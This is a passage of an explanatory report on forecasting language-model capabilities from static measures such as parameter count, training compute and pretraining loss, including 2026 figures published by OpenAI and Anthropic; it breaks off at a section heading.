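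Li cites two estimates of how much information a model's weights can hold. Allen-Zhu and a different Li trained models on invented facts and estimated about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues estimated about 3.6 bits for GPT-type models, and found that models memorise until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalise. A model with 7 billion parameters would hold at most 14 billion bits (1.75 gigabytes) by the first estimate and about 25 billion by the second. If it stored only founding years, 14 billion bits would be enough for about 1.5 billion of them.

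Real models store far less, because the same weights must also hold grammar and skills. A fact must also appear many times in training for a model to retain it. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Capacity sets only an upper limit. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model answered 40 per cent of a set of factual questions after ordinary training and 4 per cent after training on anonymised text.

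Scores rise with the logarithm of size because a few facts appear on millions of web pages, a great many appear on only a handful, and larger models retain rarer facts. Li sorted questions into seven tiers of obscurity and modelled accuracy in each with an S-shaped curve like the one in Epoch AI's index, but with the logarithm of parameter count in place of capability. The curves for the rarer tiers rise at larger sizes. Averaging the seven curves gives something close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in size adds a similar number of points.

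This theory also predicts that factual recall should not benefit from the training improvements that have made small models much more capable. Li cites the Densing Law, a finding that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. By that rule, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on exam questions such as MMLU. If recall followed the same rule, accuracy on Li's questions would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month among models of the same size. Across 100 models with known release dates, Li measured a rise of 0.13 points a month, which was not clearly different from zero. The 95 per cent interval reached 0.33 points a month, or about 12 points over three years, so the data are stronger evidence against the fast improvement than against a slow one.

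The relationship between parameter count and factual recall is therefore not just a by-product of newer models being larger. Many other static properties would fail this test.

### Estimating hidden sizes from recall

Since recall depends on size, a researcher can work backwards from a model's answers to estimate a parameter count that its developer keeps secret.

Li estimated models' parameter counts from their accuracy on 1,400 factual questions. Many ask for the founding year of an obscure institution. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one verifiable item, such as a paper or a co-author. Li tested 93 models whose sizes are public, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a line relating accuracy to the logarithm of size, with an R² of 0.91. To check the line, Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others.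 The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.48, and 72 per cent were within a factor of two. For a new model, the 90 per cent prediction interval extends about threefold in each direction, so an estimate of 1 trillion parameters has a range of about 330 billion to 3 trillion.

By this method, several of the closed models are plausibly larger than the largest open one, but the individual estimates are uncertain. Li found that changing the scoring rules shifts them, though it barely moves the overall line. Models with strict safety training may refuse to discuss named people, which hides tens of percentage points of knowledge, so their estimates are minimums. Li also dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right. This removes faulty questions, but it also favours questions on which larger models do better, which probably explains some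 of the high R².

The relationship is much tighter within a single family of models. Li reports that Kandpal and colleagues found an R² of 0.98 between accuracy on rare facts and the logarithm of model size among the BLOOM models, which one research project trained in several sizes.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests recall of well-known texts instead of obscure facts. It measures how accurately each model reproduces fragments of various lengths, which gives a profile of accuracies. One method compares two profiles to decide which model is larger. The other reduces each profile to a single number and converts it into a parameter count. On models of known size, both methods gave reliable lower bounds. Recall can give only a lower bound, because a model can easily memorise less than its size allows. On closed models, the methods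 recovered the order of sizes within developers' product lines. The results also suggested that some developers had greatly enlarged their models from one generation to the next, while others had kept to a fixed maximum size.

Estimating a model's size from its AA-Omniscience score can go badly wrong when the estimate rests on one family of models. Hermes 4 scored 23.3 per cent with 70 billion parameters and 30.2 per cent with 405 billion when both wrote out their reasoning. A line through these two points, with parameters on a logarithmic scale, predicts 38 per cent at 3 trillion parameters, the size that Elon Musk has given for Grok 4. Grok 4 scored 41 per cent. But the same line puts Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 56 per cent, at nearly 300 trillion parameters. Hill-Smith used the firm's chart of all the open models to put it at perhaps 5 to 10 trillion, but said he had "absolutely no idea".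 Google has probably found ways to get more recall from each parameter, at least on these questions.

### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, because a router picks only a few of its sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. The total count includes all the experts, while the active count includes only the weights used for a given token. Developers often put both in the model's name. Qwen3.5 397B A17B, for example, has 397 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active. In an ordinary, or dense, model the two counts are the same.

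The Qwen3.5 models are useful to compare because they come from one developer and one generation. The accuracies below are from the same results page and are for the versions that answer without writing out their reasoning.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 | 27 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B | 35 | 3 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5 122B A10B | 122 | 10 | 18.6 |
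| Qwen3.5 397B A17B | 397 | 17 | 24.3 |

The dense model has the most active parameters but ties for the lowest score. Ranking the models by total parameters matches their order by score, apart from the tie. Li found the same pattern in a larger sample of mixture-of-experts models, where total parameters predicted recall with an R² of 0.67 and active parameters with only 0.41. *Predictable Confabulations* also plots these models by total parameters, and the trend holds across 28 models with an R² of 0.71.

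The storage theory explains the difference. A fact held in one expert takes up no computation while the model answers other questions, but the model can still recall it when the router picks that expert. George Cameron, the other founder of Artificial Analysis, pointed out on the podcast that the cost of running a model depends more on active than on total parameters. Companies that serve many users therefore have a reason to build models with a large total and a small active share. Training compute also depends on the active count, so a mixture-of-experts model can have far more room for facts than its training compute would suggest.

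### Skills that size predicts less well

A model's factual recall is a poor predictor of its other skills. Jackson and colleagues compared their results with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time combined ten tests of reasoning, coding and other skills. Llama 3.1 405B did well on the Omniscience Index, although it scored below newer models on most tests. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on the Intelligence Index but poorly on the Omniscience Index, largely because they guessed so often. Small specialist models that beat much larger ones on a single task are a more extreme example of uneven skill.

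Size also does not determine which fields a model's knowledge covers. In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in the sciences but sixteenth overall. These rankings use the Omniscience Index, so they reflect caution as well as knowledge, but they show that users cannot infer from a single recall score which fields a model knows well.

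A counting test gives a cleaner comparison because it requires no knowledge. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, showed 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter a repeated with commas in between, at increasing lengths, and asked how many items there were. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. Dai and Fan chose counting because the answer depends on every item and can't be found in any single one. They suspect that long tasks make a similar demand, since an agent has to keep track of everything it has done so far.

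Models counted almost perfectly up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Writing out reasoning used 224 times as many tokens but did not change the median. Capacity also depended on the separator, as one model counted to 89 with commas between the items but only to 19 with section signs.

Among the 103 models with public sizes, counting capacity had a correlation of 0.69 with total parameter count. Size therefore explains about half of the variation in counting capacity, while Li's line explains 91 per cent of the variation for obscure facts. The gap is wide, although the two figures come from different samples and Li's selection of questions inflates the second. Size was still a better guide to counting than most benchmarks. Counting capacity had a correlation of 0.24 with Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions,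 0.31 with SWE-bench Verified and 0.60 with GPQA Diamond.

Dai and Fan also checked which of these relationships remained when they held the Epoch Capabilities Index constant. The relationship with GPQA Diamond disappeared, so general capability accounts for it. The relationship with METR's time horizons remained, with a correlation of 0.74 across 24 models. A model's counting capacity may therefore contain information about long tasks that the index doesn't capture, though the sample is small and Dai and Fan found the relationship by screening 66 benchmarks.

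As with factual recall, active parameters added nothing to the prediction once the total was known. Storage probably doesn't explain why the total predicts performance on counting, because counting requires no stored facts. More likely, developers give their largest models the most computation and the most careful training, so a high parameter count is partly a sign of other advantages.

### Judging a model from its weights alone

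Parameter count is the number of weights in a model, regardless of their values. In 2021 Charles Martin, Tongsu Peng and Michael Mahoney proposed a way to judge a network from the values, without running it on any data. A network's weights are stored in tables called matrices. For each matrix W, they calculated the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which measure how strongly the matrix amplifies its input in different directions. In a matrix of random numbers, these eigenvalues stay within a narrow range. Training produces a long tail of large ones, and the number of eigenvalues of size λ falls roughly as λ^−α. They estimated α for every layer and averaged the results, counting layers with a larger top eigenvalue more heavily.

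They applied the method to hundreds of public models, many of them image classifiers. Among models of the same design, those with a lower average tended to have higher reported accuracy. The method also distinguished well-trained models from poorly trained ones, which simpler measures based on the overall size of the weights often failed to do. Among language models, they found signs of poor training in OpenAI's original GPT. These signs were much weaker in GPT-2, which was trained on far more text.

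Later work gives the method some support. In 2023 Yang, Mahoney and colleagues compared 28 measures of this kind on 51 language models from eight families, including GPT-2 and BERT, an early Google model. Measures based on the long tail correlated with performance better than more popular ones. But all the models are tiny by the standards of 2026, and the study looked at how well each model did its main task. The results are evidence that the weights can be used to judge how well a developer trained a model, which is a narrower question than how many kinds of task the model can do.

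## Training compute: from the Llama families to Claude models below 10^26 operations

Training compute reflects both a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, so it might predict breadth better than parameter count does. It predicts capability well within a model family but much less well across families and years, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of each operation.

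### A slope and an offset

Ho and colleagues put both facts into one equation:

C = k × ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations in its training, k is a slope and b is an offset. The slope gives the gain from using more compute with the same recipe. The offset covers everything else that makes a model better, including better data, so two models with the same training compute can differ in capability only through their offsets. Capability is measured on an earlier version of the index's scale, which sets the difficulty of the common-sense test WinoGrande at zero. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

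Ho and colleagues estimated the slope within each of three families of Meta's Llama models and averaged the results to get 0.168. Multiplying compute by ten therefore adds about 0.39 units of capability. At that rate, reaching GPT-5's capability with GPT-4's training recipe would have taken roughly 500 times GPT-4's compute.

They then used the average slope to calculate an offset for every model whose training compute they knew or could estimate. Among models that were the most capable when they came out, the offset rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. But the uncertainty is very large. The table shows the results of applying each family's slope in turn to all the models, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

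| Family that supplies the slope | Slope k | Yearly rise in offset | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

Together, the intervals range from no gain to a 50-fold gain. The top of that range comes from Llama 3.1, whose low slope implies that compute does little for capability and that better recipes therefore account for more of the progress. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of this slope but had no strong reason to exclude it.

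The equation also assumes that better recipes raise the offset but don't change the slope, which Ho and colleagues considered its most important weakness. If a new method helps large training runs more than small ones, the yearly saving might be greater at 10²⁵ operations than at 10²¹, but they had too little data to check. They also left out distilled models, because some of the compute behind them went into training another model.

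The offset also rises unevenly. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.35 units a year until the spring of 2024 and by about 0.69 units a year afterwards. Every model that set a new high after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capability over the following year, because the trend did not reflect the effect of a training method that developers had not yet adopted.

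### What a fixed amount of compute buys

Suppose a developer reaches some capability with 10²⁶ operations. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, another developer could reach it with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations a year later, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. At the ends of Ho and colleagues' range, the requirement after two years would be either still 10²⁶ or down to 4 × 10²².

A developer who trained a new model with 10²⁶ operations every year would gain about 0.3 units of capability a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, without increasing compute. Two years of these gains would cover more than half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Under Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability into METR's time horizons, a 0.3-unit gain would roughly triple the horizon. Knowing that a model took 10²⁶ operations to train is therefore of limited use without knowing when it was trained, which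 is a problem for any law that sets a fixed threshold.

### How fast the gain is

Ho and colleagues got very different answers from the same data when they changed the method. When they estimated the slope from all the models at once, it rose to 0.22 and the yearly gain fell to 2.7-fold. The 2.7-fold figure is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so the slope for compute includes some of the recipes' effect. A regression on compute and release date together gave a 20-fold gain. They also compared earlier models with later ones that matched them using less compute, and found yearly reductions in compute of 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of around 10-fold.

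Comparing individual models can be very misleading here. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. The two companies had recipes of different quality at the same time, so treating the gap as a month of progress and extending it over a year would give a false gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

An experiment with small models gave a much slower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose a published model recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six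 years, or slightly less than twofold a year.

The gap between twofold and sixfold probably has several causes. Patel and Han tested only public pretraining methods, whereas the offset in Ho and colleagues' equation also includes improvements in post-training and methods that companies keep secret. Patel and Han's largest compute budget was also ten million times smaller than 10²⁶ operations, and some methods may help little in runs that small. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations but 4 in a run of 10²⁵. If many methods behave like this, small experiments understate progress at the frontier, and Ho and colleagues' fixed slope is wrong.

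The answer also depends on what one counts as an efficiency gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points to the work needed to keep chips busy as they get faster and training spreads over more of them. Suppose a company does a much bigger training run than last year but still uses the same share of its chips' theoretical speed. An outsider would record more compute and no algorithmic progress, although the company needed new methods to keep that share from falling.

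Newer models aren't always more efficient, either. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply in an online debate about algorithmic progress, compares three model families on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation of a text. Gopher, from 2021, reached the same score as Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, both from 2023, with roughly a tenth of the compute. Gopher's developers had described no algorithm that obviously explained the difference. By the sixfold estimate, a tenfold advantage equals more than a year of progress.

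A sixfold yearly gain is a reasonable central guess for frontier models, but forecasts that compound it over several years are very uncertain. After three years, a forecast that assumes a sixfold yearly gain is 27 times as large as one that assumes a twofold gain.

### Forecasting within one family

Most of these difficulties disappear when the recipe stays the same. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how far ahead compute can predict performance in that case. They used Pythia, a family of open research models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, including copies saved partway through training. Training compute across these models spanned five orders of magnitude. They tested them on 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems from MATH. Each model made many attempts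 at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any of a set number of attempts succeeded.

Their formula resembles the scaling laws for loss:

−ln P = E + A/Fᵅ

P is the share of problems that the model solves, F is its training compute, and E, A and α are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. To test the formula, they forecast the score of the model with the most training compute, about 2.2 × 10²² operations, using constants fitted only to models with less. They then compared the forecast with the model's real score. They repeated the test with different limits on the training compute of the models used for fitting.

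On GSM8K, with one or 100 attempts per problem, the forecast became reliable once the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target. With 10,000 attempts, the fit needed models within about 1.5 orders of magnitude. When only smaller models were available, the errors grew and the constants were unreliable.

With one or 100 attempts, the remaining error was about 10 per cent of −ln P. That means a forecast of between 47 and 54 per cent for a model that solves half of the problems, and between 3.7 and 6.7 per cent for one that solves 5 per cent. These are good forecasts, but to get them a developer has to train and test a model with at least a hundredth of the target's compute. The evidence also comes from a single family, whose largest model used less than 1/4,000 of 10²⁶ operations.

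Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a second formula with separate terms for parameters and training tokens. It matched the models trained with less compute more closely but was hardly any better at forecasting the performance of the model trained with the most. A third formula used the probability that a model assigned to correct written solutions. Its constants were already stable when fitted to models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target, although its forecasts were about as accurate as the others. This probability is not a static property of a model, since measuring it requires problems and solutions from the task itself.

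Forecasts for single tasks looked less promising in 2022, when researchers found that a task's past improvement with scale did not predict its next improvement. This is partly because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. If a model's capability rises in four equal steps, its expected score on a test might go from 2 per cent to 12, 50, 88 and then 98 per cent. The gains are 10, 38, 38 and 10 points, so a gain of 10 can come just before a gain of 38, and a gain of 38 can be followed by another 38 or by only 10.

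Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Owen, which found that compute predicts benchmark scores moderately well, but that forecasting is especially hard before scores start to rise steeply. They also cite an earlier paper by Schaeffer and others, which showed that predictability depends on how the task is scored. Forecasts are therefore most reliable when the training recipe is fixed, the target model uses not much more than a hundred times the compute of the largest model tested so far, and existing models can already do the task some of the time.

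### Separate slopes for separate skills

A forecast for a single test says little about breadth if other skills respond differently to compute. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, replaced the single capability score with several skills, such as mathematical reasoning and following instructions. For each skill, their equation is:

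ability = family's starting level + slopes × the model's size and training tokens

This resembles Ho and colleagues' equation, but each skill has its own set of slopes, which are the same in every family, and its own starting level in each family. The starting level describes how efficiently a family turns its resources into that skill. Each benchmark draws on one or more skills, and its expected score follows an S-shaped curve that rises from the score expected from random guessing, which is 25 per cent on a test with four options.

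Suppose a model scores 50 per cent on a mathematics test and 50 per cent on a test of following instructions, and guessing doesn't help on either. A larger model from the same family has 1 unit more ability in mathematics but only 0.2 units more in following instructions. If each test draws on its skill with a weight of one, the larger model should score about 73 per cent in mathematics and 55 per cent in following instructions. With a pass mark of 70 per cent, the extra scale has added mathematics to the tasks the model does well, but not following instructions.

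Cai and colleagues applied their framework to hundreds of models and 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested open models on identical questions. They found that patterns specific to each skill, which varied between benchmarks and families, described the results better than a single law. Ruan and colleagues had already let families scale differently, but their method needed a separate coefficient for every pair of family and benchmark. According to Cai and colleagues, this made it fit and predict poorly.

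These results are compatible with the strong correlations between benchmarks, as long as every skill improves with scale to some degree.

### Claude models below 10²⁶ operations

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published some facts about its training compute through Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, two of its founders, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less. McCandlish made the same point in a post on X and added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude.

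Anthropic had given one such figure before. According to a note published by Willison (2025) in March 2025, the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger.

Kaplan's explanation is that rapid improvements in algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, adds that Kaplan considers total training compute a much weaker guide to capability than pretraining loss. Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Compute would still matter a great deal, because developers also use it for experiments and generating training data.

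McCandlish expects algorithms to improve even faster as AI systems do more of the research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also said that Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, although it cannot see their data. If he is right, the same amount of compute can produce different capabilities at different companies even in the same year, as it apparently did for GPT-5 and Grok 4.

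The disclosure does not name the models it covers, and it would be less surprising if they were mainly the smaller ones. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reported that the figure includes post-training, so Anthropic did not reach it by leaving out reinforcement learning. But in the same discussion Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the Mythos and Fable models, which include the most capable that Anthropic has released, could have taken more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guessed that Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that the models below 10^26 were earlier versions of Opus.

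Nesov had estimated that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Based on the disclosure, he now thinks that Anthropic used about half as much chip time on them as he had assumed. Some of the remaining difference may come from the number format. Chips perform more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones, so the same chip time can produce a higher count in 8-bit arithmetic. Nesov's old figure assumed 8-bit arithmetic, and he now suspects that Anthropic used 16-bit. An operation count is therefore less exact than it looks unless the number format is given.

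The disclosure still allows a rough check on the yearly efficiency gain. Ho and colleagues' data, from late 2025, included at least three models with an estimated training compute of around 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. A Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ must have surpassed those models with under a third of their compute. This is consistent with a sixfold yearly gain, which would reduce 3.5 × 10²⁶ to about 6 × 10²⁵ in a year, but not with the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, which is no gain at all.

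The check is reliable only if the estimates for the older models are accurate, and outsiders may have overestimated those as well. Anthropic also published an upper limit for a group of models without naming them or giving a figure for any one of them, so nobody can yet place Claude models on a line like the one for the Llama families.

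## Pretraining loss: the curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Pretraining loss has an advantage over training compute as a predictor because developers measure it on the finished base model. If two companies use the same number of operations, the one with better data or algorithms will usually produce a model that predicts text more accurately.

The leading companies rarely publish their models' pretraining losses. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such limits would work only if loss predicts what a model can do. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and several objections.

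### The case for a single number

Pachocki argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. This process is simpler than the collection of techniques, each of which may seem to aim at a specific ability.

Prediction and compression are equivalent because the better a model predicts text, the fewer bits are needed to store it. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a suitable code can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. The average number of bits per token is the loss divided by ln 2. OpenAI's GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904, or about 1.30 bits per token, so it could compress a million tokens of the test text to about 163 kilobytes. GPT-6.2 Astra, with a loss of 0.761, could compress the same text to about 137 kilobytes.

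Compressing text this well takes skills beyond spelling and grammar. To predict the total at the foot of a receipt, a model has to add up the prices above it. To predict the next line of a program, it has to keep track of what the program does. People used many skills to write the text that models learn from, so a model that predicts the text better has probably acquired more of those skills. According to a post by Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for training models, the team that built GPT-4.5 relied on loss more than on task benchmarks, reasoning that a model that predicts unseen text well must have found structure in it.

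Loss also has practical advantages. According to 机器之心's summary of Pachocki's reasons, it condenses broad ability into one number and does not reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks. It might also show that a model has improved before anyone has designed a test for its new abilities. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which matters if that stage carries its own risks.

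Some older evidence supports Pachocki's view. In 2022, researchers found that a base model's loss strongly predicted its results on 74 multiple-choice tasks, whatever its size. Loss was a better guide to the models' behaviour than size or training compute.

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that Pachocki associated a loss of about 0.99, which GPT-3.5 reached, with the fluent conversation of the first ChatGPT. GPT-4 reached about 0.91. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

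He made most of these matches after the fact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin made the same objection to the strong form of the scaling hypothesis. The forecast for 0.70 to 0.68 is a little better because it gives a range in advance, but "transformative" does not specify a task that could prove the forecast wrong.

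### How a small drop in loss can hide many skills

In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues at MIT proposed the quantization model of neural scaling, a theory that connects a model's loss with the number of skills it has. It assumes that a network's ability consists of many separate skills, or quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. Some skills help to predict a large share of tokens and others help only rarely. Training reduces the average error, so a network learns the most frequently used skills first, and a larger network also learns rarer ones.

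Suppose the kth most common skill is used in proportion to 1/k², so that the second is needed a quarter as often as the first and the tenth a hundredth as often. The first skill then accounts for about 61 per cent of all uses. Suppose also that the loss rises by 1 whenever the model needs a skill it lacks.

| Skills learned | Uses not covered | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006 |
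| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.0006 |

Learning skills 11 through 100 lowers the loss by 0.052, while learning the next 900 lowers it by only about 0.005. On a test with one task per skill, the second step would add ten times as many tasks as the first, for about a tenth of the drop in loss. This is because loss weights each skill by how often the test text requires it, whereas a count of tasks weights every skill equally.

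The frequency of the kth most common skill in real text probably falls more slowly than 1/k². In the quantization model, the exponent of the scaling law determines how quickly it falls. Doubling the parameter count lowers the loss by about 5 per cent in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law. If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, GPT-6.2 Astra, whose loss is 16 per cent lower than GPT-4o's, would have about ten times as many skills. The calculation applies a 2020 result for small models to much larger ones, so it shows only how sensitive the count might be.

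Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem made of many small subtasks. The network learned the subtasks one by one, while the average loss fell smoothly. They also looked for skills in a small language model by grouping tokens that required similar changes to its weights. One group involved continuing a sequence of numbers, and another involved starting a new line in fixed-width text. These results make the theory plausible, but it doesn't cover skills a model gains after pretraining.

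The theory also explains why the choice of test text matters. OpenAI measured loss on source code from its own internal codebase, so a model could learn or lose a skill such as diagnosing illness from a description in Swahili without any visible change in that loss.

### What the published figures contain

The table lists the published losses with each model's score on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, as 机器之心 reported them. Lower losses and higher index scores are better. The four models marked "internal" were unreleased or, in OpenAI's case, have no published index score.

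| Model | Developer | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal, November 2026 | OpenAI | 0.732 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
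| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal, August 2026 | Anthropic | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal, September 2026 | Anthropic | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies measured loss on different test text, so their losses are on different scales. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are only a point apart on the index, although one has a loss of 0.761 and the other 0.243. The index scores are not strictly comparable between companies either, because Anthropic tested its own models with the best internal settings and OpenAI's models with publicly available settings.

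Among the seven most recent Claude models, ranking by loss gives the same order as ranking by the index, except that Opus 5.5 and the internal model from August swap places. The rank correlation is about 0.96. But all seven date from the same half-year, and ranking them by month agrees with the index about as well. Anthropic also improved its post-training over those months, so this group can't separate the effect of lower loss from the effect of being newer.

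Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 make a better comparison because they went through post-training in the same batch. Fable 5.2's loss was 0.006 lower, and it scored two points higher on the index. This is consistent with loss predicting capability when post-training is the same, but it is only one pair.

GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its index score is 10 points higher. Neither is a reasoning model. When reasoning models are included, ranking by loss no longer matches ranking by index score.

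### Why reinforcement learning does not appear in the loss

GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.002 lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss to three decimal places, yet 3.7 scores 10.5 points higher than 3.5. Most of that gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model to write out its reasoning.

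The published loss is for the base model, so it leaves out whatever a developer adds by reinforcement learning. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and post-training as making that knowledge accessible. On this view, o1 had little more knowledge than GPT-4o but could use it far better.

Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 70 per cent of the time. It solves the whole problem about 17 per cent of the time. If reinforcement learning then taught it to check its work and correct two thirds of its mistakes, it would get each step right 90 per cent of the time and solve about 59 per cent of such problems. The pretraining loss would stay the same, because it is measured on the base model, before reinforcement learning.

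Measuring the loss after reinforcement learning would not solve this. Loss depends on the probability that a model gives to each next token of text it did not write. A reasoning model's advantage is that it can write many tokens of its own before it answers, which it cannot do when its loss is measured. Pachocki acknowledges that this kind of reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

Kaplan points out that a limit on loss set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan still regards loss as an excellent research tool, because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. For models that will go through the same post-training, that forecast is most of what a developer wants to know.

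### Models with the same loss at different dates

With only a few models from two companies, it is hard to judge how much capability developers add without lowering the loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates this from 19 open-weight reasoning models, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov ran every base model on the same text, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences in how the models split text into tokens.

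Ivanov then fitted models' scores on Epoch AI's index as a linear function of base-model loss and release date. The fit explained 90 per cent of the variation. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52 per cent of the rate of progress would have continued if the loss had stayed constant, with an interval of 35 to 75 per cent.

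Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in breadth. If one came out in January 2025 and the other in July 2026, the fit puts the later one about 10 points higher. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 where the earlier model scores 50 per cent, the later model should score about 89 per cent. With a pass mark of 80 per cent, only the later model passes, and no static measurement of the base models would distinguish the two.

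The release date in this fit stands in for everything that improved outside pretraining, including any extra effort to do well on popular benchmarks. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result carries over to the leading closed models. If developers could not lower the loss any further, they would put more into post-training than they did in 2025 and 2026, so progress at a fixed loss might be faster.

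But the high R² is good evidence that loss is a partial predictor. Two numbers were enough to place a model on the index fairly accurately, across developers, sizes and dates. One of them was static and came from running the base model for a few hours.

### A faster fall in loss that the index did not follow

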